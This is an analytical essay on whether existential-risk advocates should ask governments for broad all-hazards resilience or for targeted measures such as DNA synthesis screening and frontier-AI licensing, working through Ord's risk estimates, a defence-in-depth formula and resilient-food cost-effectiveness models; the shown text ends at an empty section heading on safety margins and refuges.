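# General resilience or measures against particular hazards: what advocates of existential-risk reduction should ask of governments

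## What are advocates choosing between?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing most of its potential. A small community of researchers, campaigners and donors wants governments to reduce such risks, but its members disagree about what to ask for. Some requests address a single danger, such as engineered pathogens or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Others would make a government readier for almost any crisis, for example by putting a senior official in charge of rare disasters or by keeping staff and supplies in reserve. An advocate can want both, so the disagreement is over which to put first. It depends on a few distinctions that people in the field often fail to make.

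### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Many writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) quotes it as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter version in *The Precipice*, which the online essay *What is existential security* quotes as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The essay lists three forms this destruction could take: extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia that it never escapes.

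Legislators have not always used the philosophers' definition. In the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so a collapse that left a few million survivors with no way to recover would not count. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves accepts extinction as a useful concept but argues that it leaves out some cases that matter.

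A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers, so the category is wider than existential risk. The standard example of a global catastrophe that was not existential is the Black Death. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Global catastrophic risk*, it killed about 10 per cent of the world's population without obviously affecting humanity's long-term potential. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time, and much of the debate over existential risk takes place on its forum.) A catastrophe or a slower change can also be a risk factor, which means that it raises existential risk without itself causing the existential catastrophe. Climate change, for example, might raise political tensions and so hasten a nuclear or biological war.

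Many advocates are longtermists. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney roughly describe longtermism as the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. On this view, the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards, so even a small reduction in the risk could be worth a great deal.

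Nobody knows with any precision how large the risk is. Beckstead reported that some people who had studied the question put the chance of a catastrophe destroying civilisation within a century above 10 per cent, but he warned that such figures involve subjectivity and selection bias. Advocates ultimately want a state that Ord calls existential security, in which the risk is low and stays low, because even a small risk adds up over time. At a constant risk of one in a thousand a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

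### Broad and targeted measures

Beckstead's thesis also introduced the distinction between broad and targeted ways of shaping the far future. He was writing about altruists in general, and his examples have little to do with government. A targeted attempt aims at a specific effect or a fairly narrow class of effects. A broad attempt relies on what Beckstead called ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child may later do more productive work and the parents may have more time, which changes things for the people around them, and so on, in ways nobody can predict. Improving education for talented young people is very broad, trying to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere between.

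Beckstead thought no one knew which end of the spectrum held the best opportunities, and as far as he could tell, no one was seriously investigating the question. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice in terms closer to a government's, as one between working on the specific pivotal challenges humanity will face and strengthening humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges.

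Almost everything that advocates ask of governments would count as fairly targeted on Beckstead's original scale, since even the most general office for managing risk has a much more definite purpose than better schools. "Broad" and "targeted" therefore need narrower definitions for public policy. A broad measure is a policy for reducing many risks at once, including risks that nobody has yet identified. A targeted measure is a policy for reducing the risk from one named hazard or technology.

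"Broad" also combines two separate ideas. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of causal paths from an action to its goal from the number of causal steps along each path. Promoting peace has many of both, since it could reduce existential risk in many ways, each through a long sequence of events. Handing out bed nets against malaria has few of either, because someone distributes the net, a family hangs it, and it keeps the mosquitoes off. But an action can have many of one and few of the other, and some writers use "broad" and "narrow" only for the number of paths and "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps.

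To use invented numbers, suppose a measure can work only through one chain of five steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success. The whole chain then succeeds about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If the measure has three such chains, independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 70 per cent (1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)³). If all three also depend on a single parliamentary vote with a 20 per cent chance of passing, the figure drops to about 14 per cent.

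Lobbying usually has to get past one bottleneck before it can have an effect in many ways. Robert Wiblin (2015), in *What is a broad intervention and what is a narrow intervention?*, gave the example of a campaign to change education policy, which must first change the law and may then have many paths to impact. Even a broad request to a government therefore depends on the government agreeing to it. Wiblin also noted that counting steps is somewhat arbitrary. His rule of thumb was to ignore anything at least 99 per cent likely to happen, but how much to group together as one step is still a matter of taste.

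In a reply to Wiblin, Owen Cotton-Barratt was most suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, because one mistake anywhere in a single long chain can make the whole plan fail. He would also hold direct, narrow plans to a higher standard of proof than broad ones, because the proof is easier to get.

### The all-hazards framework

The fullest attempt to turn a broad approach into a programme for governments is *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), by Rumtin Sepasspour, a former official in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It borrows the all-hazards approach from emergency management, where planners prepare for many kinds of emergency together because different emergencies require similar governance and response. Joint planning is cheaper and works better than preparing for each emergency alone, and Sepasspour argues that the same holds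 for global catastrophes.

He divided the policies into two types. Overarching policy manages global catastrophic risks as a set, and covers assessment, warning, planning, disaster response, recovery and public communication. Cross-cutting policy starts from an ordinary field of government that touches several of the risks, such as infrastructure, health, economics or foreign policy. For example, a health policy might reduce more than one catastrophic risk, or several catastrophic risks might threaten the health system, in which case hospital planners ought to take them into account.

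Sepasspour's case rests on common causes as well as efficiency. In *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather to the shared drivers of geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. He complained that policy too often addresses one risk at a time and misses the chance to deal with several at once.

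The analogy with emergency management seems strongest for response. Evacuation, emergency communications and extra medical staff are useful after a flood or an explosion, and plausibly after many worse disasters. The analogy is weaker for prevention, because stopping someone from building a pathogen has little in common with making an AI system safe. Sepasspour also has a stake in the answer as co-founder of Global Shield, which lobbies for all-hazards policy.

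### Where real requests fall

Most broad requests concern one of three things. Risk governance covers the offices, assessments, duties and audits a government uses to identify risks and assign responsibility for them. Crisis capacity is the staff, plans, stockpiles, communications and exercises that a government can use in any emergency. General resilience is a society's ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of shock.

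Many policies fall between these and a measure against one hazard. Some address a class of hazards, such as all pandemics or everything that could ruin harvests worldwide, and others address a risk factor. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) urge researchers to look for instruments that address several risks and drivers together, and *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats governing drivers as central. Work on a risk factor may still be very specific. *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, from Founders Pledge, describes a $200,000 grant to the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, to resume what it calls the only bilateral US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues, after gaps in funding had nearly ended it. The grant supports one set of meetings about one class of weapon, but less hostility between the two countries could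 lower other risks as well.

The table lists nine requests from the widest reach to the narrowest, and three of them need some background. RAND, an American research organisation, assessed global catastrophic risk for the US Department of Homeland Security (RAND 2024). Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of continuity plans, which set out how agencies keep functioning through a disaster. According to RUSI's profile of Jobe Solomon, Global Shield's director of NATO policy, his task is to turn the resilience commitments in Article 3 of the NATO treaty into enforceable standards.

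| Request | What it would involve | What it bears on | Steps before any risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chief risk officer | One senior official answers for risk across all departments | All risks, including unforeseen ones | Many: the officer has to find a gap, persuade ministers and see a department act |
| National assessment of global catastrophic risk | Analysts study the worst hazards side by side | Every hazard they include | Many: somebody has to act on the findings |
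| Review of continuity plans | Agencies check whether they could keep working through a disaster | Anything that disrupts government | Several: agencies have to fix what the review finds |
| Enforceable NATO resilience standards | Allies meet measurable targets for withstanding attack | War first, other large shocks besides | Several |
| US–China nuclear dialogue | Experts from both countries keep talking | Great-power conflict, a risk factor | Several, and hard to trace |
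| Food reserves | The state stores food against a global shortfall | Nuclear winter, huge eruptions, other harvest failures | Few |
| Pathogen-agnostic surveillance | Laboratories look for any unusual genetic material, without a list of known diseases | All pandemics, natural or engineered | Several: a warning helps only if a response follows |
| DNA synthesis screening | Firms that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer | Engineered pathogens | Few |
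| Licensing of frontier AI | Developers need permission to train or release a system | Frontier AI | Few on paper, but the regulator has to be able to recognise a dangerous system |

The placings are rough, and someone else might move a row or two. Measures that cover more hazards tend to help less directly. A chief risk officer might help with any hazard, but only after several other people have acted. Food reserves are an exception because they cover a fairly wide class of disasters and help almost directly. Advice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge on how national governments can understand extreme risks belongs almost entirely at the top of the table. It includes better risk management, more use of futures analysis and more scientific expertise inside the state.

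### Two meanings of resilience

"Resilience" is probably the most confusing word in the debate, because two professions use it differently. In disaster management it means the ability of a community or country to absorb and recover from shocks, mostly events such as floods, storms and earthquakes. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in *Risk governance*, measures success by lives saved, fewer people affected and smaller economic losses. Its underlying drivers include poverty, weak building codes and rapid, unplanned urbanisation, but not geopolitical competition or technological advancement, which are two of the three drivers on Sepasspour's list.

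People who study existential risk use "resilience" to mean humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. It is the last of three layers of defence, after prevention and response. A flooded region can get help from elsewhere, but if harvests fail everywhere or trade between continents stops, there may be no outside help. Ordinary planning rarely covers disasters on that scale. Governments often prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of a risk that they choose to plan for, which is usually much less severe than the worst possible.

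Boyd and Wilson (2025), for example, examined a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazard resilience. They praised its attention to anticipating hazards, but objected that it focused on familiar local natural hazards and left out global catastrophic risk. They wanted it to cover large-scale nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions with global effects, and bioengineered pandemics. An advocate who asks for resilience could therefore find that the government spends the money on flood defences, which may be well worth having but may do next to nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

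### Why advocates have to choose

Advocates have to choose because their resources are too small to press for everything at once. In *Global Shield global catastrophic risks advocacy*, Open Philanthropy announced $2.32 million over two years, or $1.16 million a year, for Global Shield, which planned to start in the United States and Australia. Riesgos Catastroficos Globales faced a tighter limit. According to *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastroficos Globales team*, it had hired people to study food security, pandemic detection and AI regulation in Latin America and Spain, but could afford to concentrate on only one of the three. It chose food security during a nuclear winter and asked donors to fund the other two.

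Governments face a version of the same problem. According to the Government of Canada's *Global Existential Risks* (2023), the whole debate comes down, for policymakers, to how they should spend limited attention and money on threats that differ in likelihood and timing. *Tips for advancing GCR and food resilience policy*, which draws on interviews with nine policy experts and a survey with seven responses (a small sample, and one sympathetic to effective altruism), concludes that in many cases only governments have the resources to tackle the problem. That makes access to the people who run them about the scarcest thing an advocate has. Someone who uses a half-hour with a minister to argue for a chief risk officer can't also use it to argue for DNA screening, and may not get another that year.

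## How can the value of the two approaches be compared?

An advocate who gets half an hour with a minister should presumably ask for whatever would lower existential risk the most, allowing for the chance that the minister says no. Comparing a chief risk officer with DNA screening in that way requires a common scale. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) supplied a simple one in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, where they worked out how the chance of extinction depends on the three defence layers of prevention, response and resilience.

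### Three chances to stop an extinction

Take a single risk over a fixed period, such as engineered pandemics between now and 2100. Let c be the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe happens. Let g be the probability that, given a catastrophe, the response fails and it becomes a global one. Let e be the probability that, given a global catastrophe, resilience fails too and humanity dies out, whether at once or because the survivors never recover. The probability of extinction is then

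p = c × g × e

The multiplication doesn't require the three layers to be independent of one another, because g and e already take the earlier failures as given.

Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, which makes p 1 per cent. A measure that takes 0.05 off e lowers p to 0.5 per cent. Taking 0.05 off c lowers p only to 0.75 per cent, and taking 0.05 off g lowers it only to 0.9 per cent. Cutting e has the largest effect here because an absolute cut in one factor lowers p by the size of the cut times the other two factors, and c × g is larger than c × e or g × e. Relative cuts are simpler, since halving any one factor halves p.

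Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve most often with the money they have. A probability near 1 is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, it does global damage almost immediately, so g is close to 1 and a response can do little to lower it. Planners would do better to spend the money on deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, or on securing food supplies, which lowers e.

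Returns also diminish within each layer. Once a government has taken the cheap preventive measures, the next halving of c may cost more than the first halving of e, and with a large enough budget it will end up spending on all three. This argument applies only to large budgets, so a government might reasonably spread its money over every layer, but a small campaign with enough staff for one request is probably better off asking for the cheapest halving it can find.

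So far the formula covers only one risk, and the choice between broad and targeted measures is about several. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the extension but don't pursue it. It involves giving each risk its own three factors and adding up the products:

P ≈ c₁g₁e₁ + c₂g₂e₂ + … + cₙgₙeₙ

(The sum slightly overstates the total, because humanity can go extinct only once.) A targeted measure lowers one or more factors in a single term, while a broad measure lowers a factor in many terms. If a broad measure cuts that factor by a fraction r in each term it reaches, total risk falls by r times the sum of those terms. A broad measure can therefore match a targeted one even if its r is small, provided that it reaches most of the risk.

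General resilience may protect against fewer hazards than its supporters hope. Isolated, self-sufficient refuges might lower e for a pandemic or an asteroid winter, but they would probably do little against a gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet. Their r may also be small, since Beckstead has argued that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. Early detection and contingency plans lower g for dangers that spread step by step, such as epidemics, but not for an asteroid.

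Risk factors are harder to fit in, because they can change any of the three probabilities for any of the risks. A regional war that never becomes a global catastrophe might still ruin the cooperation countries need against several other dangers. The paper gives a smaller example from the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport did not cause the collision by itself, but it diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion removed a safeguard by ruling out the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

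The layers also interact, which makes the comparison harder. Travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment, which would improve g but worsen e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left such interactions out of the formula, and they called it "an open and important question" whether work on specific risks, clusters of risks or underlying risk factors does the most good at the margin.

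### Ord's estimates as a worked example

For most risks nobody has credible values for c, g and e separately, but Toby Ord has published estimates of the final probabilities. *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, reproduces the table of them from *The Precipice*. The table gives the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which includes permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. It fits the formula only if e means the chance that a global catastrophe becomes an existential one.

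| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 | 10.00% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2.00% |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.30% |
| Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each | 0.02% |
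| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Negligible |

The entries add up to about 19 per cent, but Ord's total is 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. About half of the gap could be double counting, since the chance that at least one of the risks occurs is 17.8 per cent, or 1 in 5.6, if they are independent. Rounding would account for the rest.

A broad measure that cut every entry by 1 per cent would lower the sum by 0.19 percentage points, as much as cutting AI risk alone by 1.9 per cent or the risk from engineered pandemics alone by 5.7 per cent. But general resilience may be little use against a hostile AI system. If the measure did nothing about AI, it would lower the sum by only 0.09 points, as much as cutting AI risk alone by 0.9 per cent or the risk from engineered pandemics alone by 2.7 per cent.

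A measure that helps only against the familiar hazards does much worse. The rows of the table from nuclear war downwards add up to about 0.32 per cent, so a resilience programme limited to them would have to reduce that risk by 31 per cent to match a 1 per cent cut in AI risk. About 59 per cent of the non-AI risk is in the two rows for unforeseen and other man-made risks. Ord's "other" row includes nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios, and nobody can model an unforeseen risk.

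Ord described these numbers as "rough personal estimates", and in the book he said that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. He explained the two largest in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The figure for AI combines a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

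Ord started his estimate for pandemics with natural ones. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and if the natural extinction risk had been 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be low, unless it has risen recently. There is no such record for engineered pandemics, and Ord put their risk far higher because some people might design a disease to kill as many as possible. That seems a good reason to think engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 1 in 30.

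The blog post *Exaggerating the risks part 13* makes this objection, arguing that Ord gives too little support for the figure. Its author had already found little credible support even for the estimates of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, many of which are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists. *Critical review of The Precipice* reassesses Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics. It argues that even if these risks deserve more attention than they get, their size matters, because Ord's central claim is that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk.

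Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, and he found the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were very round and none of the risks had changed that much. Even a tripling of nuclear risk would add only 0.2 percentage points to the sum of the risks.

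Larger changes do affect the comparison. The next table repeats the calculation with some deliberately rough alternatives.

| Assumption | Sum of risks | 1% off everything equals this cut in AI risk | 1% off everything except AI equals this cut in AI risk | …or this cut in engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 19% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| AI three times higher | 39% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
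| AI three times lower | 12% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Engineered pandemics 100 times lower | 16% | 1.6% | 0.6% | More than all of it |
| Unforeseen and other risks ten times lower | 14% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| AI and engineered pandemics both ten times lower | 7% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 18% |

Someone who accepts the sceptics' view of engineered pandemics but keeps the rest of Ord's table should value DNA screening less and broad measures relatively more. Someone who is more worried about AI than Ord should care mostly about whether a broad measure reduces the risk from AI. If the sceptics are right about both risks, broad measures compare well with targeted ones, but total risk is also much lower, so a minister has less reason to spend time on either request.

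The 1 per cent is arbitrary throughout. On Ord's figures, a pound spent on a measure that reduces every risk does as much good as a pound spent on AI risk if it achieves a little over half the proportional cut. But nobody has measured how far a chief risk officer or a screening law lowers any of these risks, and the effects of two measures that sound equally sensible could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

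### Where the money already goes

Where the numbers are missing, one option is to look for neglected work. If people do the cheapest and most useful things first, an extra pound should do more good where little has been spent. According to the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions, Ord argues that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so even people who disagree about their merits should favour targeted work. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports his estimate that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. One of his examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's when Wiblin and colleagues interviewed him.

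A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Suppose broad work has 20,000 times as much money as targeted work. An extra pound would do more good in broad work only if doubling broad spending were worth over 20,000 times as much as doubling targeted spending.

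The ratio of 20,000 to 1 depends, however, on what counts as broad spending. It is plausible if broad spending includes schools, scientific research and economic development, which are close to Beckstead's original examples, but hardly anyone who spends that money has extreme risks in mind. A primary school doesn't do the work of an official who checks whether departments have plans for the worst hazards. If only one pound in 10,000 of broad spending pays for work comparable to the official's, the ratio falls to 2 to 1.

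Ord doesn't seem to think that his argument rules out such officials. In the same evidence to the Lords, he asked for a deputy national security adviser to take responsibility for extreme risks across government, alongside smaller units for particular hazards such as AI and biological threats. He also attached a paper by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who found that Britain had no set process or oversight body to ensure that departments' risk plans were adequate. That makes it hard to argue that such oversight was over-funded.

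Still, some ordinary spending reduces extreme risks as a by-product. Hospitals and emergency services, for example, would help to contain a severe pandemic, and they already have large budgets. Neglectedness therefore looks like a fairly strong argument against asking for a bit more general resilience, but a weak one against asking for risk governance that deals with the most extreme hazards.

Funding can also change quickly. Ord says that the MacArthur Foundation provided about 45 per cent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it pulled out, and that experts had to leave the field just as the risk was rising. So an estimate of neglectedness from a few years ago may be a poor guide to where the next grant should go.

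### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) attempts a full comparison that includes costs. Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war or material from a huge eruption blocked the sun for years. They might also help after a smaller shock, such as a new crop disease, so preparing to produce them is a measure against a class of hazards. The paper compares this preparation with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do every human task at least as well as people do.

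They built a separate submodel for each option and measured both by the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar would save. Most inputs were ranges, so they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew as many as 32,000 random combinations of inputs to produce a spread of results. They ran the food submodel with two sets of inputs, one chosen by David Denkenberger, who drew partly on a survey of researchers, and the other by Anders Sandberg. The average values differed a good deal.

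| Input for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| How long the preparation stays useful | 20 years | About 75 years |
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% a year | 0.5% a year |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a 10% fall in world food production | 3% a year | 0.9% a year |
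| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

The submodel calculates the benefit by multiplying the chance of each disaster by the loss it would cause, the share of that loss that preparation would prevent and the number of years the preparation stays useful. It then subtracts at most a few per cent for moral hazard, the possibility that governments with a backup food supply would worry less about nuclear war and keep larger arsenals.

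The AGI submodel starts from an existential risk of roughly 5 per cent, about half of Ord's figure. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would avert another 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. Adding one researcher now costs $6 million over a career and leads to a total of 2.3 extra researchers. Multiplying these averages, and allowing for the higher value of early additions, implies that each $6 million removes about 0.02 per cent of the risk from AGI.

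The average dollar of the first $100 million spent on resilient foods was 20 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AGI safety with the survey inputs (with 92 per cent confidence that it was better) and 10 times with Sandberg's (97 per cent). For the next dollar, the ratios were 400 and 100, because under $1 million had been spent on resilient foods so far. The last dollar of the $100 million was still about six times as cost-effective with the survey inputs and three or four times with Sandberg's. Reversing the result required setting between three and five of the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once.

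They also listed many weaknesses. Only eight of the 32 researchers they approached answered the survey. Four of those eight had links to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods and ran the survey, and two had co-written the paper. The questions presupposed that preparation would do some good. The AGI submodel drew on unpublished work because there was no other credible public model. Above all, they thought that nobody can predict an action's effects on the very distant future with much confidence, and that this mattered more than any uncertainty inside the model. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published reviews of the paper, to which the authors replied. Taylor (2023) summarised the reviews in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.

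The much lower estimate of nuclear risk in Ord's table raises a further doubt. In Sandberg's version, humanity loses an expected 0.035 per cent of its potential to nuclear war each year (0.5 per cent of 7 per cent), and in the survey version 0.25 per cent. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century comes to 0.001 per cent a year, 35 times lower than the first figure and 250 times lower than the second. By rough arithmetic, putting Ord's figure into Sandberg's version would turn the average food dollar's tenfold advantage into a threefold advantage for AGI safety. The next dollar would still be about three times as valuable if spent on food, though Ord's higher figure for AI risk would halve that ratio.

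Part of the difference comes from definitions. Denkenberger and colleagues count any lasting damage to humanity's prospects, including a greater chance of some later catastrophe. Ord counts only existential catastrophes caused by nuclear war itself. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that great-power war effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century, and using that figure for nuclear war would close much of the gap. The difference between the two sets of food inputs is even larger for a 10 per cent shortfall, where the assumed losses differ by a factor of more than 400. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether a disaster that most people survive would do much harm to the long-term future, and the survey respondents and Sandberg gave very different answers.

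In a companion paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues applied the same method to disasters that knock out electricity and industry. They estimated a 50 to 88 per cent chance that spending about $40 million on preparation would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. They still considered AGI safety more important overall and thought it should receive more money in total. Both can be true because the first few million dollars for a tiny field can do more good than the next few million for a larger one. A small group choosing a single request should care mostly about where the next dollar would do the most good, but a government setting whole budgets also has to consider the totals.

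### How soon the danger comes

Ord's table treats the next hundred years as a single period, but a measure can reduce only the risk that is still to come when it starts working. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord discussed how the value of different kinds of work depends on when people do it. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about it, so early work on the details may turn out to be useless.

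The other considerations mostly favour starting some kinds of work early. A project's course is easier to set at the beginning than to change once the project is large. Self-improvement, such as learning skills, helps in all the years that follow, and so does growth, such as recruiting people who will do more of the work later. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that it has to happen in a certain order, so adding people at the last minute can't make up for lost time. Ord concluded, in the version that the Global Priorities Project shared, that people should do more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the decade ending in 2024 and concentrate more on specific risks after that.

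Ord was writing about people who work on existential risk, but the same reasoning applies to a government. A new risk office can lower risk only through other departments, so it might take ten years to make much difference. If the danger comes in year five, the country will have got almost nothing for its money, but by year thirty the office may have improved preparations for several hazards, including some its founders had never heard of.

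Since nobody knows the date, the sensible thing is to discount the measure by the share of the risk likely to arrive before it is ready. Go back to the broad measure that cuts every entry in Ord's table by 1 per cent, and suppose that 60 per cent of the AI risk and 10 per cent of all the other risk comes too soon for it. It is then worth as much as a 1.2 per cent cut in AI risk, down from 1.9 per cent. A targeted measure that took effect straight away would keep its full value. (These percentages are invented, and someone who expects dangerous AI within five years would use a much higher figure than 60.)

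Ord himself doesn't expect AI to make every slow measure pointless. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people trying to make the change go well should choose their portfolio of work with that uncertainty in mind. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improving AI systems probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in their abilities. On that view, a ten-year project still has a fair chance of being ready in time, but it would be unwise to rely on slow projects alone.

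The discount applies to slow measures of either kind. An international treaty on frontier AI is a targeted measure that could take many years to negotiate, while a crisis exercise is a broad measure that might expose a bad plan within months. Denkenberger and colleagues wanted donors to spend most of the $100 million for resilient foods within a few years, because a nuclear war could start at any time and experts in related fields, such as biofuels, could begin the work almost at once.

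## Do unknown risks favour general measures?

Donors can pay for resilient foods before a nuclear war because people already know what such a war could do to harvests. Nobody can prepare in that way for an unimagined hazard. Several writers therefore conclude that people who want to protect the future should mostly make society better at coping with whatever happens. They tend to argue by imagining someone in the past who tried to plan for the present.

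### Planning from 1500 and 1800

The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions collects three of these stories. In Beckstead's, a man in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and sets out to help future people communicate over long distances as well as possible. He has no idea how anyone might invent a telephone, so drafting designs would be pointless. Beckstead thinks he should become a teacher, say, or fight political and religious threats to scientific progress, and leave the telephone to descendants who will know more.

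Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, game theory, biology or computation. If he bets on one specific issue that will matter centuries later, he will almost certainly be wrong, but he might still have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom would be useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task, and so spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, because economic growth eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes. The EA Forum notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made the same point decades earlier by asking what Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen.

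Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, recommends actions that seem likely to do good across many scenarios, such as encouraging institutions from which everyone gains. He doesn't think people can just leave out whatever they don't know. As Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik’s Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, explains, Tomasik rejects the convenient assumption that the unknown effects of an action cancel out, which would allow people to count only the effects they have good data on. (A House of Lords committee later used a similar argument to ask for generalised resilience.)

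The stories are persuasive, but the people who wrote them all knew how things turned out. Only Branwen's is about extinction, and it is unclear whether his investor would have made extinction less likely. Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, favours growth as the way to reduce risk in the long run. But growth paid for nuclear weapons as well as vaccines, and on Ord's figures existential risk this century is far higher than the natural risk people faced in 1500.

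The stories also support the case for teaching, science and peace, which are broad in Beckstead's original sense, but hardly any advocates ask ministers for those. The nearest thing to crisis capacity in 1800 would have been something like a public granary or a quarantine station, and neither would have been much use against a nuclear war.

### How far Ord's reply goes

Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. A targeted measure against one of those technologies should therefore achieve far more than any targeted measure could have in 1500.

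This seems to me a good answer to Branwen. His Englishman couldn't have identified a real threat to work on, and couldn't have deflected an asteroid even if someone had told him about them. But a government today can require firms to screen the DNA they sell. The same point partly answers Tomasik, who doubted that anyone could pick a specific area of focus "more than a few decades out"; an advocate who wants a law that will reduce risk over the next twenty years doesn't have to see further than that.

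Over a century, though, the list of hazards is likely to change. Most people listing hazards in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, and most in 1950 would have left out engineered pathogens. Ord allows for this by rating unforeseen man-made risks as highly as engineered pandemics. His reply therefore justifies targeted work on the dangers people can already name, but such work cannot reduce the substantial risk from unforeseen ones, which makes up a larger share of the total the further ahead a government plans.

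### Safety margins and refuges

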